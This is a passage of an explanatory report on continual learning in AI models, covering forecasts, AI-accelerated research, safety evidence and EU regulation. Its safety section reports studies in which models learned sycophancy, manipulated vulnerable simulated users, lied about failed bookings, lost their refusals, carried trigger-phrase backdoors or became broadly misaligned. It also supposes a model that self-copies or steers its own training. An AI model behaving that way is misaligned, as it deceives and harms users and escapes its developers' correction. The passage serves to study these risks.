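Patel also argues that the ability will arrive gradually. He compares it to in-context learning, which developers were still improving five years after GPT-3. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected people to work out how the first version worked by using it, and other laboratories to soon copy it and improve it slightly. He accepts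 that a laboratory would win outright if it gained the complete ability before its rivals had any warning.

Patel also points out that the leading companies have kept overtaking one another, although people had predicted that chat users' engagement or model-generated data would let one laboratory pull away. He suspects that staff moving between companies, rumours and reverse engineering erased each lead. Rivals can also train on the outputs of a leader's model, and GPT-6 Astra has become the favourite target of such copying, according to Mowshowitz.

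The record is good evidence that rivals would copy the method, but weaker evidence that they would catch up. A rival can learn how a leader updates its weights without getting the experience behind the updates. Dissatisfied chat users could also switch products easily, whereas Patel himself expects companies to find it hard to drop a model that has learned their work. So even if no laboratory dominated the whole field, one might hold a lasting lead in tax or insurance because it entered that field first. Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. A model that does 95% of a job still needs a person to do the rest, so the last 5% may be worth more to an employer than the previous 20%.

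### A model that never finishes training

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known scenario in which a frontier model keeps learning. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains Agent-2, a model "built to never really finish training". From January 2027, OpenBrain updates the model's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated.

Agent-2 learns mainly inside the laboratory. Most of its training is reinforcement learning on a growing set of difficult tasks, including video games, coding challenges and research problems. OpenBrain adds large amounts of synthetic data and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. It decides not to release Agent-2, partly because the model could hack into servers and copy itself there, and partly because it wants to use the model for its own AI research. Agent-2 therefore has no outside customers to learn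 from.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 speeds up AI progress through the work it does for OpenBrain's researchers. It triples the company's rate of algorithmic progress, while the latest version of its predecessor, Agent-1, doubles it. Daily updates help by improving Agent-2 between major versions, but the scenario would change little if OpenBrain froze the model for a month at a time and then replaced it. *AI 2027* is therefore better read as a forecast of AI-assisted research than of learning from users.

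### What frozen models have achieved

Successive frozen models have kept improving, which suggests that learning on the job isn't essential to every kind of progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year from April 2024, and a later estimate, using data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year. Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index, as Mowshowitz notes, so newer scores may not be strictly comparable.

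METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released less than two and a half years later. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. The January update raised the number of tasks that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and most of the tasks are in software engineering. A second horizon, for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, is always much shorter and better indicates what people can delegate without checking.

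These trends show that AI can progress without learning from use, and Patel doesn't claim otherwise. His argument is about whole jobs, and even 16 hours is only two working days. In his December essay, he wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted.

In a passage quoted in *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*, on the newsletter aichats, Sutskever also said that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), similarly interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Models' lack of a researcher's accumulated experience might well explain this, but so might unreliability or poor choice of experiments, so even if Naam is right, the cause is unclear.

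The economic evidence for Patel's view has weakened since he wrote. He said that laboratories' revenues were four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and took this as a sign that models were nowhere near as capable. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, based on the half-year figure in National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. At that rate, one company would take in about $68 billion a year, roughly 1/300 of $20 trillion. The gap is still very large, but it has shrunk quickly with no sign that the models learn on the job. Revenue is a rough measure of ability, though, because it also depends on prices and on how fast companies adopt a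 product.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also accelerate without models learning after release, if developers use them to build better ones. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

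The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the overall pace has doubled, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

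*AI 2027* allows a rough comparison. Its multipliers cover only better algorithms, which account for about half of all progress in the scenario. If the other half continued at its old rate, doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic progress to run three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). OpenBrain reaches that speed with Agent-2 in January 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz likewise judged METR's result to be several months ahead of the scenario.

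The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch's public index shows no comparable acceleration up to September, partly because METR could count models that Anthropic had not released and Epoch could not.

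Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying they kept other developers from learning how to go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

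Anthropic has since told investors something similar. It filed its registration statement, known as an S-1, on October 26. In an amended version quoted by Mowshowitz, the company says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous capabilities. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic adds in the filing that it has not found any current model to be over this threshold, is still evaluating the data, and has sometimes been slow to notice an acceleration.

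An S-1 has to warn investors about risks, so the word "may" commits the company to little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further, calling it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

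How far this can go without learning on the job depends partly on how much of research is programming. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code (Fortune, 2026). If researchers had spent half their time coding, and every result needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding would only double the number of results. A reader made a similar calculation in response to Thomas Kwa of METR, who had tried to infer the speed of research from the eightfold figure, using assumptions that some of his colleagues disputed. But if non-coding work limited research this strictly, the amount of useful code could not have risen eightfold either. So either researchers can replace some of their other work with more code, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking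 longer about each one, or much of the additional code contributes little.

Patel doubts that AI-assisted research can remove the need for efficient learning. In the December essay, he finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a machine that has it. He also argues that if laboratories expected to automate research soon, they wouldn't bother teaching models to make PowerPoint slides.

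The second argument is weak because laboratories need money in the meantime. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a loop in which revenue pays for computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. Income from making slides for consultants can therefore help pay for the research. Patel's first argument would be stronger if the automated researcher had to work alone. At Anthropic, people mostly use models as assistants, so they can supply the experience and judgement that the models lack. This has apparently been enough to double the pace on well-defined tasks. McCandlish summarised METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, so it is unclear whether the speed-up would continue without people.

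Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data. METR was not confident in this view and had changed its mind several times. A forecaster can therefore expect rapid improvement in 2027 whether or not models learn from use. Faster research would also make it more likely that someone finds a good method for learning from use.

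### What a forecaster should look for

If learning from use mattered, a model would get better between releases. To test this, an evaluator could give the same product new tasks of equal difficulty every month, with its memory switched off and its tools unchanged. A frozen model's score should stay level. A steady rise, especially on work that developers have no practice tasks for, would suggest that use was improving the model's weights. Composer comes closest to showing such a rise, but Cursor attributes gains of only a few percent to real sessions.

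A sudden rise would be less convincing, because the developer might have installed a new model. Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. On November 9 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model. A tester who followed Claude through that date might see an improvement that did not come from anything earlier versions had encountered in use. To tell the two causes apart, testers would need the developer to disclose when it changed the weights and what data it used.

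The other sign would be an advantage that grew with the number of users. Comparing whole companies won't reveal it, because users also bring in revenue, which buys computing power, so a popular model could pull ahead on money alone. Todd estimates that frontier companies' revenue grew 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. Observer reports that Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

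Comparing fields within one model would be better, because the company and its budget are the same. Suppose a model has many users in insurance and few in shipping, and the developer has built practice tasks for neither. If the model then improves much faster at insurance, experience from use is a better explanation than money. Developers of open models usually don't get this experience back, so if pooled learning became important, open models should fall further behind closed ones in the fields with the most users, even when their developers spend as much on training.

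## What happens to a model's safety when it is trained on use

A model that learns from its users can pick up harmful lessons as well as useful ones. No developer openly runs a frontier model that learns continuously, so there is no public record of how safely one behaves over months of use. The closest evidence comes from an ordinary update that went wrong, experiments with simulated users, further training of finished models, and agents that revise themselves.

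### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

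A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

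An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If one change makes ratings a quarter of the total reward, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.83 to 0.68. If a second change of the same size raises their share to half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Either change alone would leave the honest answer ahead, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

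OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

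This is strong evidence that a faulty model trained on users' approval can pass an experienced developer's tests. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the fault, because OpenAI gave only an early assessment and did not isolate their effect. The model's weights also stayed fixed after the update was released, so OpenAI had only one change to undo. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, about 19 more versions would have been released between Thursday and Monday, each trained from a faulty starting point.

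### Users who reward the wrong answer

People noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it affected so many users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on approval can also produce harm that only a few users see. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that had already received safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those rated thumbs up or thumbs down, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

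In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. In another, it tried to book travel with a tool that failed without users being able to see it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the tempted users and to tell travellers that their bookings had gone through.

All the simulated users in these runs rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to as little as 2%. Without being told to look for vulnerable people, the model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, and it behaved properly with everyone else. If honest answers please 98% of users and harmful encouragement pleases the other 2%, a model that is honest with everyone wins 98% approval, while one that can tell the groups apart wins 100%.

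Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did not help much in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the trained model began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

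The experiment involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it was not limited to one small model. The result applies most directly to a general assistant that learns from ratings. A coding model such as Composer has some protection because flattery won't make a program run, although a programmer may still approve code with a flaw that appears later.

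### Losing refusals through harmless training

Training can weaken a model's safety even if nobody rewards anything harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the model gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. More aggressive training settings generally did more damage.

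Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion on Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
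| Llama, adapter only | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, adapter only | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 steps. Those steps also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so they damaged more than its refusals. Teaching the model 10,000 extra refusals beforehand did not protect it well. It still complied with 59.6% of harmful requests after training on the 100 examples.

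Guo and colleagues argue that the damaged model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they copied the internal state of the safe model's last layer into the damaged model as it began to answer the same request. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing over complying. Starting each answer with an apology also helped, cutting compliance in one version from 59.6% to 2.1%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had warned that no firewall separates the weights responsible for safety from the rest. These results suggest that refusals depend heavily on a small part of the network, which may make them easy to break but also gives developers something specific to protect.

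In both studies, the models learned from answers that someone else had written. A model usually changes less when it learns from its own answers, as described in the earlier comparison of training methods, and neither study tested that kind of training on harmless data. But an employer who supplies corrected documents or example answers would be training a model in much the same way as these studies did.

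### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A model can also learn a bad habit in one kind of work and show it in others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. In their main experiment, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, claiming for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When they trained the newer GPT-4.1 in the same way, the rate was about 50%.

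The researchers chose those questions to bring out the effect, so 20% is not how often an ordinary user would see it. The trained models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a test that checked only refusals could miss the change.

The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training implies. If so, a system that learned from a company's code without knowing why people had written it could draw the wrong lesson from a harmless security exercise.

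Later work has complicated this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely, and that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data.

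Few workplaces would train a model only on sabotaged code, so the original experiment is a poor guide to how often emergent misalignment would occur in use. Reward hacking is a more likely route, since a model that learns on the job will sometimes find a shortcut that scores well. Betley and colleagues cite research in which training on such shortcuts also produced emergent misalignment.

### Limiting and repairing the damage

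One defence is to limit how far an update can move the model. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, adapters prevented most of the damage from training on 100 examples, but a much smaller share of the damage to Llama from 5,000. Penalising changes in the model's answers may also help it learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work by Soligo and others that uses such a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to find ways of doing this.

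In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) repeatedly estimate how risky the model is becoming during training and adjust the limit on its updates accordingly. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights stayed aligned through both harmless and hostile training and still performed competitively on the new tasks. Goel and colleagues conclude that the apparent trade-off between safety and learning comes from training methods that do not adapt. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the risk estimate continuing to work as the model changes, and months of updates would be a harder test.

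Choosing safer data is difficult. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples which weaken safety can pass a filter because they contain nothing for it to catch. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) therefore proposes selecting examples by the weight changes they cause. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce the problem without removing it. Llama complied with 52.7% of harmful requests even after training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, compared with 76.2% after training on randomly chosen examples.

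Developers can also mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better. Guo and colleagues had more success by doing safety training after the Alpaca training. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero in models damaged by 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough for models trained on 5,000. The repaired models kept most of their knowledge, but knowledge tests don't reliably show whether a model has also started refusing harmless requests.

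Williams and colleagues' failure with a 75% share of safety data is consistent with this, because their simulated users kept rewarding harmful answers throughout, whereas Guo and colleagues began the repair after the harmless training had stopped. A system that learns continuously is more like the one Williams and colleagues studied, so a developer would probably have to correct the reward as well as add safe examples. *An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason for caution. It found that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once largely because the responses differed in length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

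Some repairs adjust a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, using a pattern taken from the original model. The rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. That is a large improvement, but a developer could hardly release a model that still gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the test questions.

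### Agents that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems that improve themselves with little human control over what they learn. Their experiments are therefore closer to learning after deployment than most, although they all took place in a laboratory.

Some of the systems changed their weights. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested after this kind of training had become less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also ran the method on two models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and saw safety decline gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, a much smaller gain than Guo and colleagues got from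 their repairs. After another agent practised operating a computer, concentrating on its own failures, it lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

Similar failures occurred even when the weights were frozen. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for dangerous code requests fell from 99.4% before the tasks to 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Telling the model to treat those memories as reference material and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

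In a simulation of customer service, an agent that remembered past cases behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. At round 60 its safety collapsed. Shao and colleagues contrast this sudden failure with the gradual decline in safety when a model's weights are updated. The contrast is plausible, but it rests on one simulation with ten test requests at a time. A single event could also mislead a system that updated its weights after every session.

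Agents can change their tools too. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the first task could be unsafe for the second. Agents built on eight leading models of the time acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some agents also had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most careful model rejected it only 7.3% of the time, or 69.0% when the researchers told it to check for safety. In another test, after software automatically redesigned an agent's workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of dangerous coding requests, down from 36.3%. The new workflow generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed, which was sometimes the most harmful.

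The researchers wrote many of these cases to expose particular weaknesses, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are not forecasts for current products. The experiments do show that banning weight updates would leave some of the risk.

### Drift, sabotage and self-influence

A developer needs different defences depending on why a model has changed. Drift can occur without bad intent, as in the gradual decline under Absolute-Zero and the loss of refusals after training on Alpaca. Drift often affects many requests, so the developer has a reasonable chance of finding it by comparing the current model with the original.

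Someone who deliberately corrupts the training data can aim for a much narrower change. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a chosen phrase. To a developer who did not know the phrase, the model would look almost as safe as before. Learning from the public gives attackers more chances to plant such behaviour. Limiting how much any one source can contribute to an update and recording where each example came from would both make this harder. Williams and colleagues add that users might produce a similar effect by accident, if the model learned to behave harmfully only with people similar to them.

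A model can also influence its own training, because its actions determine what it experiences. The customer-service agent granted the refund that later misled it, and models trained with Absolute-Zero invent their own tasks. Records of where the data came from are little help, because every example is genuine. The developer has to consider which experiences the model's choices have made common or rare.

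More worryingly, a model that understood how its answers would change its weights might choose those answers to preserve or acquire particular aims. None of these experiments showed a model doing this. Williams and colleagues found written reasoning in which their models justified manipulating users, usually for the users' own good, but they warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answers. Winning a user's approval is also a simpler aim than steering one's own training.

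### Does updating more often raise the risk?

Suppose that each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful change that the developer's tests miss. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such change in n updates is

1 − 0.999^n

| Schedule | Updates a year | Chance of a missed harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Every two months | 6 | 0.6% |
| Every day | 365 | 31% |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 83% |

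The 0.1% figure is invented, and using it for every schedule probably overstates the risk of frequent updates. A daily update contains about one sixty-first as much learning as one that covers two months. If risk were proportional to the amount of learning, the yearly total would be about 0.6% on either schedule. Guo and colleagues' results give mixed support for that assumption. When they trained adapters, 5,000 examples did more damage than 100. But when they trained all the weights, 100 examples did at least as much damage to refusals as 5,000 in five of six cases, so dividing the same learning into small updates would not necessarily make each one safe. A developer making frequent updates would also have less time to test each one.

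The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because successive updates usually share a reward, a data source and a set of tests. Suppose that nine in ten developers never miss a harmful change, while the tenth has a flaw in its process that gives each update a 1% chance of a missed one. The average is still 0.1% per update. With daily updates, the average chance of missing at least one harmful change in a year falls from 31% to about 10%, but for the developer with the flaw it is 97%. That developer would gain more from finding the flaw than from updating less often.

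Drift violates the assumption in the opposite direction. If refusals weaken through small losses that add up, like the losses of knowledge described earlier, the formula may count no harmful changes.

It also leaves out how long a harmful change lasts. OpenAI took about four days to notice GPT-4o's sycophancy and start withdrawing the update. If every fault lasted four days and each update had a 0.1% chance of introducing one, daily updates would produce an average of 1.5 faulty days a year, compared with about half an hour for six releases a year. Quick reversal limits the harm on both schedules, but the difference between them remains. It also cannot take back advice that someone has already followed or a payment that an agent has already made.

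Frequent updates make a sudden fault easier to locate if the developer saves every checkpoint. Daily updates produce 365 checkpoints in a year. The developer can test the middle one, rule out the half that cannot contain the start of the fault, and repeat, which takes at most nine tests. The developer can then restore the last good version and retrain it on the later data, leaving out whatever caused the fault. If the model drifts gradually, no single checkpoint marks the start of the fault, so the developer has to decide how much of what the model has learned to give up.

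## How testing and regulation would have to change

Most rules for advanced AI apply around the time a developer releases a model, and are written for models that stay the same after testing. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Lawfare, 2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend considers how the audit at release could go out of date if use changed the model. A user's work might add a dangerous skill, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back a bias that the developer had removed.

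Wilf-Townsend also expects control to move away from the people who understand the models. Laboratories now create a model's abilities and know how to test them, so they are an obvious target for regulation. If each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, and few users could test theirs. He thinks this would also weaken rules aimed at a company's practices instead of its products, because some of the development would happen after the company had finished its own work. That objection is less serious if the company runs the learning on its own servers, since a rule about its practices could cover how it lets models change. He calls his predictions speculative and says continual learning may be little more than better memory.

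Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identifies another assumption behind the rules, that larger training runs produce better models. While that held, regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the computing power used to train it, and could concentrate on the few companies able to afford such runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. In January 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits. That forecast looks premature, because OpenAI still credits pretraining for part of its latest flagship's progress.

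His draft does not discuss learning after deployment, but the argument applies to it even more strongly. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If a model with 100 billion weights learned from 100,000 tokens of one firm's work every day for a year, it would use

6 × 10¹¹ × 100,000 × 365 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or less than one four-hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Yet 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of a small model's refusals in the experiments described earlier. Caputo suggests counting all the computing power used in a model's development and deployment, with cloud companies reporting unusually heavy use. He admits that this would be more intrusive, and that it might not work if dangerous abilities needed little computation. His proposal that regulators build cheap, automated evaluations would be more useful for a model that changes often.

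### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act allows for systems that learn after release. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and safety components of regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

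Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and the technical documentation covers them. The 2026 amendments changed this article, and the Commission's site still shows the earlier wording. The European Commission's *Annex IV* says the documentation must include the planned changes, the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, and signed and dated test reports.

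Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the Act's definition of "substantial modification" to a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because it looks like maintenance but may change how accurate the system is for different demographic groups. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, whether that counts depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. Schnurr wants regulators to publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as they have for medical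 software.

The exemption may be hard to use for a large neural network. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered whether a provider could calculate in advance how far a given amount of training might change a model's behaviour. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. In deep learning, developers generally can't predict the effect of new data before the data arrive.

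A provider might instead set limits on performance in advance and check each update against them. This seems compatible with Schnurr's reading, in which learning from users can be exempt if the provider anticipated it and the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Checking updates against set limits is much more practical than predicting every change, but it protects people only from failures that the provider thought to measure.

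A provider also has to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it later learns from. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if a recruitment system rarely shortlists graduates of one college, few of them will get the chance to succeed in the job. If the system learns only from the people the company hires, the lack of successes may reinforce its low scores for those graduates. The developer could reduce this bias by having people review some of the rejected applications.

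The Act's *Recital 155*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, presents monitoring after release as a way to address the risks of learning systems sooner. None of this has been tested much in practice. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

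### General-purpose models after an update

A frontier model also comes under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. Its provider must keep technical documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the definition of substantial modification does not fit them well.

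The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these rules are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A laboratory that updated its model every day would therefore have continuing duties for one model, and would not have to register 365 new ones. But it could not use the guidelines' test for a new model to decide when to repeat an evaluation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to update their risk reports when a model changes materially, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

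Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level. The firm in the earlier calculation would remain far below it. But a company that pooled a billion tokens of users' work every five hours to train a model of the same size would use 6 × 10²⁰ operations a round. If regulators added the rounds together, the company would pass a third of 10²⁵ operations after a little over three years, having released more than 5,000 versions.

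A company that crosses the threshold usually has duties only for its own modification, but the full systemic-risk duties apply if the original model posed such a risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most customers with private copies that keep learning would have no duties as model providers, however much their copies had changed.

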